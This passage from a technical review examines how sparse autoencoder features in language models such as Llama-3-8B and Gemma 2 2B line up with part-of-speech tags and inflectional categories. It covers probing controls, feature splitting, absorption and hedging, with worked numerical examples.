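| All tokens together | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Every token separate | 100% | 0.2% | 0.09 |

Many-to-one accuracy is the same whether or not "the" and "a" share a cluster, and it is perfect when every token has its own cluster. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found that it rose to almost 85% with 200 clusters on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. The result hardly changed when they learned the mapping on half the corpus and tested it on the other half. One-to-one accuracy peaked at about 25 to 30 clusters, well below the number of tags, and fell as more were added. V-measure was more stable, so they preferred it for comparing systems with different numbers of clusters.

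This problem is much worse when the SAE has more than 100,000 features and the treebank has only 17 tags. With enough lexical features, a many-to-one mapping is almost certain to succeed, but a one-to-one mapping leaves nearly all the features unmatched.

V-measure also counts clusters that a best-match score ignores. Rosenberg and Hirschberg show two clusterings with the same F score but V-measures of 0.14 and 0.39, because the errors in one were scattered over more classes. The F1 of the best single feature likewise doesn't show whether the determiners that feature misses all activate one other feature or 30 different ones.

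But V-measure requires every token to belong to exactly one cluster, and several SAE features normally fire on the same token. One could assign each token to its strongest feature, but that feature might represent the topic of the text while a weaker one represents the part of speech. So the induction measures are more useful as a warning about dictionary size than as ready-made scores for SAEs.

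### Controls for word identity and chance

A probe could reach high accuracy by memorising that "the" is a determiner and "cabinet" is a noun. To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word form a random tag that stayed the same throughout the corpus, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb and "cabinet" as a determiner. They drew the tags at roughly the frequencies of the real tags. Words with the same random tag have nothing else in common, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag separately. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

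They tested probes on the Penn Treebank's tags with vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one small hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on random tags means it could have done nearly as well on the real ones by memorising words. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

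For dependency relations, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word form one of three fixed attachments: to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it has one tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is a list of words and their tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, since it dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. This matters for SAEs because a dictionary full of lexical features makes memorisation easy, so a high control score would itself suggest that the features identify individual words. Bondielli and colleagues ran this control on SAE features, and accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.54,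 so word identity could account for a good part of the result but not all of it.

Testing on new words addresses memorisation more directly. One could select a feature using only "the" and test it on the other 40 determiners in the example. Feature A would fire on none of them and feature C on all of them, which separates the two far better than F1 did. Testing on new sentences alone is not enough, because they contain the same determiners as the old ones. Bondielli and colleagues test their groups on a held-out part of GUM, which shows that the groups are stable on new text, but a group of lexical features would also pass this test. Holding out words is easy for nouns but much harder for determiners, because there are so few determiners.

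Ambiguous words provide the opposite test, in which the word form stays the same and its role changes. UD tags "that" as a determiner in "that book", as a pronoun in "I saw that" and as a subordinating conjunction in "I know that it rained". A lexical feature for "that" fires on all three, while a feature for determiners should fire only on the first. Yun and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked their factor for "left" against tagged sentences. The test has to allow for the direction in which a model processes text, because a left-to-right model processes "that" in "I saw that" before it has any input showing whether a noun follows.

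Some agreement also arises by chance. In the 1,000-token example, a feature that fires on every token covers every determiner and has an F1 of 0.18. A fair comparison therefore uses random features that fire about as often as the selected ones. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced their selected features with random ones, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.24. This shows that the number of features alone doesn't explain the accuracy, but random features matched for frequency would be a harder test, because most features in a large SAE fire rarely. Chance matters most for rare tags. GUM's training split has only 281 symbols, and a few of more than 100,000 features may match them by chance, so researchers should select features on one part of the corpus and score them on another.

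The last comparison is with representations that don't involve an SAE. A probe on the original activation vectors measures how much information about parts of speech they contained before the SAE processed them. A probe on the model's initial word vectors measures how accurately parts of speech can be predicted without any context. Bondielli and colleagues got the same accuracy from these initial vectors as from SAE features, and slightly higher accuracy from the activation vectors at the same layer. High accuracy from SAE features is therefore weak evidence that they depend on context, and the reason to use an SAE must be that it makes the information easier to locate.

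### Tokens, thresholds and first words

Seemingly minor choices can change all these scores, such as how to handle words that the tokenizer splits. Bondielli and colleagues use the first piece of each word, which misses any feature that fires only at a suffix such as "-ness". Gurnee and colleagues discuss taking the average or the maximum over all pieces. The maximum gives a feature several chances to fire on one word, which raises recall and can lower precision. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) found that adding the vectors of a word's pieces gave about the same F1 as averaging them, but higher selectivity. Determiners are nearly always a single token, but rare nouns and names are often split, so the tokenizer could cause part of any difference between closed and open classes.

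The threshold for firing can matter even more. Counting any strength above zero treats a barely active feature like a very active one. Suppose that feature C has a strength above 2 on 80 of its determiners but on only 10 of its 60 other tokens. With a threshold of 2, its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.84, so C overtakes A. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the best value differs from feature to feature. Researchers therefore have to set the threshold on separate data, or they risk choosing one that happens to give each feature a high score. Sun and colleagues avoided thresholds when they studied features that track position in a text. They measured how far each activation vector extended along the feature's direction, even where the feature was at zero, because they suspected that the direction held information about position whether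 or not the feature was active.

Position can also produce false matches. In the short test sentences of Bondielli and colleagues, many of which begin with "I", some features seemed to respond to pronouns. When they put "1." in front of a sentence, those features responded to the number instead of "I", so they were responding to whatever came first. Sun and colleagues found features whose strength varies with the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Position can affect a treebank comparison if the model receives each sentence separately. GUM has about 18 tokens per sentence, so roughly one token in 18 would be the first that the model processes, and pronouns and determiners often come first in English sentences. Leaving out the first word of each sentence, or giving the model the preceding sentences as well, would show how much of a match depends on those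 first words.

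## Parts of speech and inflection compared with sparse features

Bondielli and colleagues compared all 17 UD tags with the features of a single SAE. They ran Llama-3-8B over the GUM treebank and took the activation vectors after layer 30, close to the model's output. A public SAE from the research group EleutherAI then turned each vector of 4,096 numbers into strengths for 131,072 features. All but 826 of these features fired at least once in the treebank.

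They first trained one probe per tag to separate its tokens from all others. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, until each fifth had been tested. The probes did well on most tags. They scored highest on punctuation and the closed classes, and lowest on rare tags such as symbols. Among the open classes, they scored highest on nouns and verbs. But the probes used many features. The noun probe gave a non-zero weight to 10,043 features, and the determiner probe to 2,647.

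### Seventeen tags and 498 features

Most of those features turned out to be unnecessary for coverage. Bondielli and colleagues needed only between 4 and 82 features per tag to reach 95% coverage. The group sizes below follow from the counts and percentages that they print:

| Part of speech | Tokens in training split | Features in group | Recall on held-out text | Distinctiveness | Groups firing per token |
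|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 29,289 | 34 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Verbs | 18,642 | 52 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Adjectives | 11,489 | 81 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Proper nouns | 10,144 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| Adverbs | 8,556 | 72 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| Interjections | 1,860 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| Adpositions | 16,655 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Pronouns | 15,197 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
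| Determiners | 14,307 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Auxiliaries | 9,682 | 28 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 5,854 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| Particles | 4,314 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Numerals | 3,368 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 2,878 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| Punctuation | 24,563 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Symbols | 281 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
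| Other (X) | 331 | 82 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.0 |

The 17 groups add up to 568 features, but about 12% of the features belong to more than one group, leaving 498 distinct features, or 0.4% of the dictionary. A classifier given only these 498 features to choose among all 17 tags reached a cross-validation accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for a probe on the SAE's features in general. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when random features replaced half of the 498, and to 0.49 when they replaced three quarters. The selected features therefore carry information about parts of speech that most of the dictionary does not.

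The groups are also stable, with recall on held-out text staying near the 95% threshold for all but the two rarest tags. But the groups are much less specific, with a mean distinctiveness of 0.27 against a chance level of 0.06. The last column of the table, recall divided by distinctiveness, gives the average number of groups that fire on a token with each tag. On an average determiner, the determiner group fires along with nearly two of the other 16 groups. On an average interjection, almost ten groups fire in total. If the tags are about as frequent in the held-out text as in the training split, an average of 3.3 groups fire on each token, and only about 29% of those firings are correct.

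Many of the errors make linguistic sense. The groups for subordinating conjunctions and adpositions overlap, and English uses words such as "after" and "since" as both. Verbs overlap with nouns, as in "to drink" and "the drink". The features match interjections poorly, partly because the annotators gave that tag to a mix of words, including "like", "well" and "God". But the adjective group also fires on many nouns, and Bondielli and colleagues take this as a sign that the features respond to a word's syntactic surroundings as well as its class.

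Bondielli and colleagues also tested the features on short sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". Average precision on these sentences was only 0.19. Recall averaged 0.94 and was lowest, at 0.80 to 0.85, in sentences beginning with "There is" or "There was". Some features from the adjective group were already active in "There is a dog", which has no adjective, and more became active in "There is a loyal dog". Each added word mostly activated features from its own group, so the researchers describe the activations as largely additive, although adding an adjective also slightly changed how many noun features fired.

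The individual features may be less stable than this suggests. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measures how many of a noun's features disappear as adjectives are added before it, and in deeper layers the loss levels off at around half. A group of features can still have nearly perfect coverage, because a noun counts as covered if any one feature in the group is active.

Judging by the probe weights, a few single features might come close to matching a part of speech. One feature dominated the probe for determiners, with a weight of about 5.5, and another dominated the probe for coordinating conjunctions, with about 4.3. Among the open classes, only verbs had a clear leader, at about 2.2, while the top weights for adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns were all 0.8 or less. But a weight depends partly on how strongly the feature tends to fire, since a weak signal needs a larger weight to have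 the same effect. Bondielli and colleagues also don't give the precision and recall of the dominant determiner feature, so it could be a feature for "the", which would explain the weight equally well. Their conclusion that there is no one-to-one match is plausible for adjectives, but for determiners and conjunctions it depends on precision and recall figures they didn't report.

### How much of the result is word identity

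Bondielli and colleagues conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role in these results. They base this on the control task in which every word form gets a random tag. The table adds the probes on vectors that had not passed through the SAE. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the 17 tags, with each tag counting equally:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
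| SAE features at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Initial word vectors | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features, random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The macro F1 of 0.78 for SAE features comes from a table in the paper. The text gives 0.97, but it also gives a gap of 34 to 37 points between the real and random tags, which fits 0.78 and rules out 0.97.

The control shows that the probe did more than memorise an arbitrary list of words, but real tags are not arbitrary. "Cat" and "dog" are both nouns, and their initial vectors are probably similar in ways that help a probe generalise from one to the other. The 0.54 can therefore greatly underestimate how much word identity contributes.

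A probe on the initial word vectors, which contain no context, directly tests how much lexical identity contributes. It did exactly as well as a probe on SAE features on both measures. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that lexical identity plays a minor role.

The SAE features may still be more than word detectors, because two probes can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The SAE probe might recognise "drink" as a noun in "the drink" but lose the same number of points elsewhere because the SAE reconstructs the activation vector imperfectly. The original activation vectors scored four points higher than the initial ones, so some useful context did reach layer 30. Measuring how much of it the features retain would require scoring both probes only on words that occur with more than one tag, and Bondielli and colleagues don't report those scores. They stress that they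 recommend SAEs only as a way to locate the information in a few hundred features, not as better probes.

Bondielli and colleagues also give word identity a larger role when they interpret group sizes than they do in their conclusion. They treat group size mainly as a measure of how varied the words in a class are. Closed classes usually need fewer features than open ones, but they warn against concluding that the model has a more unified representation of determiners than of adjectives, because a few lexical features are enough to cover a closed class. The results on the test sentences fit this interpretation. The share of determiner features that fired was constant where the determiner was always "the", and varied only where the sentences alternated between "a" or "an" and no determiner.

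Yet the number of features doesn't follow lexical variety very closely either. Covering 95% of nouns takes 34 features, fewer than half as many as for adjectives, although nouns are presumably at least as varied. This is some of the best evidence in the study for broad features. The texts range from court documents to social media and contain more than 29,000 nouns, too many for 34 features for individual words to cover 95% of them. At least some of the 34 must fire on a wide range of nouns, but without the precision of each feature, it is impossible to tell how many other words they fire on.

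The results for other layers complicate the picture further. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the main analyses near the beginning and in the middle of the model:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different features in all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Group for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Group for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Group for adpositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Group for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
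| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy with the selected features | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

They emphasise that the totals and the accuracy are stable, and conclude that the choice of layer makes little difference. But it seems to make quite a lot of difference to which features match which tags. At layer 2, nouns needed 12 features and adpositions 71, which reversed the usual difference between open and closed classes. Lexical variety can't explain the reversal, because the treebank contained the same words at every layer. Distinctiveness was also only half as high at layer 2 as at layer 15, so the 12 noun features may be ones that fire on a large part of the text.

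### Frequently firing features for content words

Such features exist in at least one other model. Sun and colleagues studied SAEs with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and looked only at features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Features that fire this often can't be specific to a rare word, so they are a good place to look for whole parts of speech.

Sun and colleagues recorded when these features fired on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, about 200,000 tokens. They merged the corpus's detailed tags into broader classes, for example by treating singular and plural nouns alike, and measured how well each class predicted whether a feature fired. Most single classes, including verbs, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, predicted this poorly. Nouns and proper nouns together did better. They then merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives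 and adverbs into one class called "meaningful words", which predicted many of the frequently firing features in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8.

The broadest match is therefore with a class that corresponds roughly to UD's open classes, a level above the 17 tags. Most linguists would recognise this as the distinction between content words and function words. The match is not exact. At layer 2, for example, one feature fired on words heavy with meaning, and its partner, with an almost opposite direction, fired on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns, which Sun and colleagues count as meaningful words.

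An AUC of 0.8 is also easier to reach than it sounds. When both the class and the firing are yes-or-no variables, as here, the AUC is the average of the share of meaningful words among the tokens on which the feature fires and the share of other words among the tokens on which it doesn't. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tokens are meaningful words and that a feature fires on 100 of them and on nothing else. The shares are 100% and 56%, so the AUC is 0.78. The feature misses 400 of the 500 meaningful words but still passes the cutoff of 0.75 that Sun and colleagues used to sort features into this class. One of their examples, a feature at layer 3, fired selectively on proper nouns.

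There is good evidence that frequently firing features in general are more than a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these features from the model's activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no features that fired so often, while removing an equal number of rarer features had no such effect. But they did this at layer 25, far from the early layers where the features for meaningful words occur. In the first few layers, the number of frequently firing features jumped up and down from one layer to the next, largely because of features linked to parts of speech. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps to chance variation in SAE training.

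### Number, gender and tense across languages

The evidence for single features is stronger for inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark categories such as number, gender, tense and case. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents a concept such as the plural once for all its languages or separately for each. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For those 23 languages, they used UD treebanks, which mark each word's inflection as well as its part of speech.

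They trained an SAE for each model on vectors from the middle layer, layer 16. Each SAE had 32,768 features, eight for every number in the vector. Bondielli and colleagues used four times as many for the same Llama model. The training text was mostly English, but the SAE for Llama also worked in other languages. It scored 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese, on a measure where 1 means that replacing the vectors with their reconstructions does not affect the model's predictions.

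Brinkmann and colleagues next trained a probe for each combination of language and inflectional category, if UD had annotations for the category in at least six languages. They added up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, and the probe predicted from the sum whether the category was present. A successful probe therefore detects that a sentence contains a plural, for example, but not which word is plural.

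To find the features behind each probe's decision, they used attribution patching. This method estimates how much an outcome *m*, here the score the probe assigns to the category, would change if a feature's strength *a* took the value it has on a contrasting input:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{contrast}} - a_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on a sentence with a plural and 0 on its singular counterpart, and the probe's score rises by 0.4 for each unit of strength. Replacing 3 with 0 should then lower the score by about 1.2. Estimating effects this way is faster than running the model once for each feature, because it covers all features together. The estimate is exact only if the slope is constant, so Brinkmann and colleagues calculated the slope at ten points between the two values.

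A few features accounted for most of the effect, and many others had little influence. The 32 most influential features for each language and category were compared across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of features common to the lists divided by the number that appear in any of them, reached 50% for some categories, or about 21 shared features for two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, even though Llama was trained mostly on English.

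They then set the multilingual features to zero and ran the probes again, counting a feature as multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. The Llama probes' average performance dropped to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. When they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features, it dropped to 64%, so a small set of features common to many languages was enough to cause almost all of the damage. This comparison is more informative than the drops themselves, which were partly inevitable because they chose the features for their influence on the same probes they used to measure the damage.

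Features shared between languages can also be tested on new words, whereas English has too few determiners for such a test. A feature that responds to plurals in English, Turkish and Hebrew cannot depend on one English word or on the letter "s". Brinkmann and colleagues inspected some of the shared features by hand and found ones that fired on plural nouns or on the past tense in several unrelated languages. However, they did not count how many plural nouns in the treebanks a feature missed, or how often it fired on something else.

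### The translation test

To test whether Llama uses such features, Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single feature while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They tested only number, gender and tense, and left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't have it. For each category, they chose the shared feature whose activations looked easiest to interpret and set it to a multiple of its highest activation in 20 million tokens of text. They changed the feature only at the last token at each step of the translation, and kept the part of the vector that the SAE could not reconstruct.

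If a feature represents the past tense, turning it up should make a present-tense sentence come out in the past. To check, they gave the finished translation back to the model without any intervention and tested whether the probe labeled it differently from a normal translation. They used 64 examples for each setting. Changing one feature was often enough to change the label, though for some categories it often wasn't. They also checked the labels for the other categories, which rarely changed. For example, turning up a tense feature seldom changed number or gender.

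This is better evidence for single grammatical features than anything available for parts of speech, but Brinkmann and colleagues point out several weaknesses. They usually set the features to strengths far above any that occur naturally, and they had to adjust these strengths for each category and language. With ordinary sentences instead of simple templates, the intervention sometimes failed or made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote, so they suggest that recognising a category and producing it may depend on partly different features.

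### Why inflection may match better than word class

The counts of one feature for the plural and 34 for nouns measure different things. The translation test shows that turning up one feature can be enough to produce a category, while the group sizes show how many features it takes to reach nearly every token of a category. A feature could pass the translation test and still miss half the plural nouns in a treebank. In the detection part of their study, Brinkmann and colleagues also used 32 features per category, which is similar to the size of many part-of-speech groups, though they chose that number as a cutoff rather than measuring it. A direct comparison would be fairly simple because GUM marks number and tense as well as parts of speech, so one could calculate coverage and precision for both kinds of category with the same SAE.

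There is still reason to expect a closer match for inflection, because an inflectional category is a single distinction, often with only two values, while a word class combines several properties. Brinkmann and colleagues note that sparse features are best suited to binary distinctions. English number may be simpler still. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that they could make models choose singular or plural verbs by removing or adding features for the plural, and that features for the singular had less effect. They conclude that number is privative in Pythia-70M, meaning that the model marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. They obtained similar results with two larger models. Privative marking suits an SAE well, because a feature is either active or at zero, but it also means that only the plural has a good match.

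Inflectional information also seems to be less tied to particular words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used probes on activation vectors to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection. In English models, accuracy for the dictionary form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined in later layers, while accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. Selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6, so the probes did much better on real inflections than on random labels. These results concern the model's vectors, not SAE features, but an SAE can only have a feature for the plural if the vectors represent the plural separately from particular words such as "keys" or "dogs".

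The model's task may encourage this separation. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model needs information at the verb that the subject was plural, but not which plural noun it was. It is less clear when a model would need only the information that a word is a noun. Different words can follow "key", "keys" and "Mary", so the model may predict better with separate features for singular nouns, plural nouns and names. If so, the features would be closer to the Penn tags, which make these distinctions, than to the UD tags, and an SAE could have good features for inflection without having any for nouns as a whole.

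This advantage may be smaller in languages with richer inflection. English mostly uses one ending for one category, but a Russian noun ending marks both case and number, and an adjective ending marks gender as well. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists a feature whose machine-written description mentions Russian suffixes, prepositions and conjunctions that express case, number, gender and aspect. The description may be vague, but Brinkmann and colleagues found more overlap where languages express categories together. Pairs of grammatical values, such as "past" and "plural", shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, while "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. They attribute this to words such as French "il", which is both masculine and singular. A feature that tracks such a form matches each category only partly.

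## How larger dictionaries split and absorb grammatical categories

The size of an SAE's dictionary can determine whether a grammatical category has a matching feature. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, Bondielli and colleagues needed 11 to cover determiners. A much smaller dictionary might have one feature for all determiners, and a much larger one might have a separate feature for each.

Dictionary size can distort a category through splitting, absorption or hedging. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature as the dictionary grows. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to fire on certain words, because a more specific feature carries the general information there. Feature hedging occurs in dictionaries that are too small. One feature has to do the work of two correlated properties, and it becomes a mixture of both. For determiners,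 the differences would look like this:

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | One for "the", one for "a", one for "this", none for the class | One for the class that stays at zero on "the", and one for "the" | One for the class, mixed with a related property such as definiteness |
| Dictionaries most affected | Large | Large | Small |
| Effect on the best single feature | Low recall | No recall on particular words | Uneven strengths, sometimes low precision |

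Splitting and absorption can be hard to tell apart. If the features for "the", "a" and every other common determiner absorbed the information that the word is a determiner, the general determiner feature would fire only on a few rare words, and the class would appear to have split.

### Early reports of splitting

Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in 2023, when they noticed that larger dictionaries often had more specific versions of the features in smaller ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for one part of speech, punctuation. A dictionary may have one feature for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation in general.

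In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they used k-sparse probes, adding one feature at a time. If the extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They found more splits in sparser SAEs. They don't regard splitting as a serious problem in itself, because the narrower features are easy to find and can be more useful than one broad feature.

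This method can't show that a broad feature ever existed. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, the features for "the" and for "a" and "an" would count as a split even if no dictionary of any size had a feature for determiners as a class. To show that narrow features have replaced a broad one, researchers have to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

Features can also combine properties that a person would keep apart. Cao and colleagues call this composition, and their example is a single feature for red triangles instead of separate features for red and for triangles. To look for such combinations, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024). The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A feature for "the" might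 similarly split into parts for determiners, for definiteness and for the word itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) states the general conclusion in its title. If this is right, comparing features with a treebank at one dictionary size mainly describes that dictionary. Even if researchers find no determiner feature in a dictionary of 131,072 features, a dictionary of 16,000 may contain one, and the model itself may still represent determiners.

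### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose that the activation vector at "the" is *p* + *c*, where *p* is a direction for determiners and *c* a direction for the word "the". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The other determiners also have *p*, and we can ignore whatever else their vectors contain. Many SAEs also require every feature's direction to have length 1. There are then two ways to rebuild the vector at "the":

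| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | *p* and *c* | (*p* + *c*)/√2 |
| Strengths | 1 and 1 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | *p* + *c* | *p* + *c* |

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the merged feature has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller. The dictionary still needs a feature with direction *p* for "a", "this" and "every", but its encoder has to keep it at zero on "the". If 60% of determiners are "the", the recall of the determiner feature falls from 1.00 to 0.40, while its precision stays the same. Over 100 determiners, the penalty falls from 160 to about 125.

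An SAE doesn't have to jump from one solution to the other. Chanin and colleagues prove that each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. They use a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). Applied to determiners, the encoder of the determiner feature responds to *p* − δ*c*, and the feature for "the" has the direction *c* + δ*p*. At "the", the strengths are

$$z_{\text{det}} = (p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_{\text{the}} = c \cdot (p + c) = 1$$

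and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ:

$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The L1 penalty at "the" is 2 − δ. With "the" at 60% of determiners and a penalty of 1 for each of the others, the average penalty per determiner is

$$0.6\,(2 - \delta) + 0.4 = 1.6 - 0.6\,\delta$$

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets directions have any length, which is why the penalty at "the" goes down to 1 here and only to 1.41 in the table. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty still falls at each step.

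The proof covers one family of solutions and doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, as the word "the" occurs only where there is a determiner, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. This also happened with a variant of TopK, which limits the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty. Merging features leaves room for another active one, so the limit has much the same effect as a penalty.

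Absorption is easy to overlook because the determiner feature keeps the direction *p*. The gap is only in the encoder, which controls when the feature fires. The feature's direction would still match a probe for determiners perfectly, and the feature's strongest examples would all be determiners.

Absorption may be only partial in less tidy data. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general property vary, the general feature had a strength of 1.00 when that property appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific property was also present at full strength. Such a feature would still cover "the" with a firing threshold of zero, but not with a threshold of 0.5.

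Another experiment used a specific property that occurred without the general one in 5% of cases. The general feature's strength then fell only to 0.67. The word "that" is a similar case, since it isn't always a determiner. "The" and "every" should therefore show more absorption than "that", which would be fairly easy to check with a tagged corpus.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real language models using first letters, because they could know exactly which words belonged to each category. They gave the model a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then had it give the first letter of a word such as "dog". For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activation vectors at the word and looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2 2B,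 with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

No SAE had features that recognised first letters as well as the probes did. The type of error depended largely on sparsity. The first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall when few features were active per token, and the reverse when many were. On average, F1 was highest with roughly 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number differed between letters.

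One feature in layer 3 seemed to recognise words that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for "s" as the main feature's was. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with s" direction.

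Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". The ablation had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues repeated it after removing the "starts with s" component from the feature's direction. The model had therefore depended on that component for the spelling of "short", and a list of first-letter features would have missed it.

They turned this case into a general measure. They first found the main features for a letter, including any splits. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features stayed at zero. On each of these tokens, they estimated how much every active feature contributed to the correct answer. They counted absorption if the most important feature was at least slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and had a much larger effect than the next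 one. The effect had to be at least 1.0 larger, measured as the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the others. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The true rate is probably higher, because their measure leaves out cases where two specific features absorb the main feature together or where the main feature still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating features at the word has little effect.

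These experiments test spelling rather than syntax. A word's first letter is fixed, but its part of speech can change with the sentence, as it does for "that". Absorption could also remove a larger share of a syntactic category. Thousands of words begin with "s", so a feature for "short" removes only a tiny part of that category, while a single feature for "the" could remove more than half of all determiner occurrences. The results therefore show that absorption is common, but they do not measure how much recall a determiner feature loses.

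The measure would also need a new task. The first-letter task has the model name the letter, but a model rarely has to name a part of speech. The new task would have to test behaviour that depends on the category, such as predicting a noun or an adjective after a determiner.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem from absorption, so they may not match a treebank with 17 tags any better. Suppose an SAE has only one feature for both *p* and *c*, and a text has 60 occurrences of "the" and 40 other determiners. If the feature has the direction *p*, the SAE rebuilds the 40 others perfectly but loses *c* at every "the", for a total squared error of 60. With the direction 0.81*p* + 0.59*c*, the total error is only about 17, because the SAE rebuilds the 40 others slightly worse but "the" much better.

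The mixed feature still fires on every determiner, with a strength of about 1.40 on "the" and 0.81 on the rest, so its recall is perfect at a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 1, it would detect only "the". Precision can fall if the second property also occurs outside the category. For example, a determiner feature with some definiteness mixed in might fire weakly on proper names, which are definite but aren't determiners.

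Chanin and colleagues introduced the term in *Feature Hedging* and found the same kind of mixture in single-feature SAEs trained on artificial data. The reconstruction error causes the mixture. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help when one property implied the other, because the mixed feature fires no more often than the pure one. With two features, absorption would replace the mixture.

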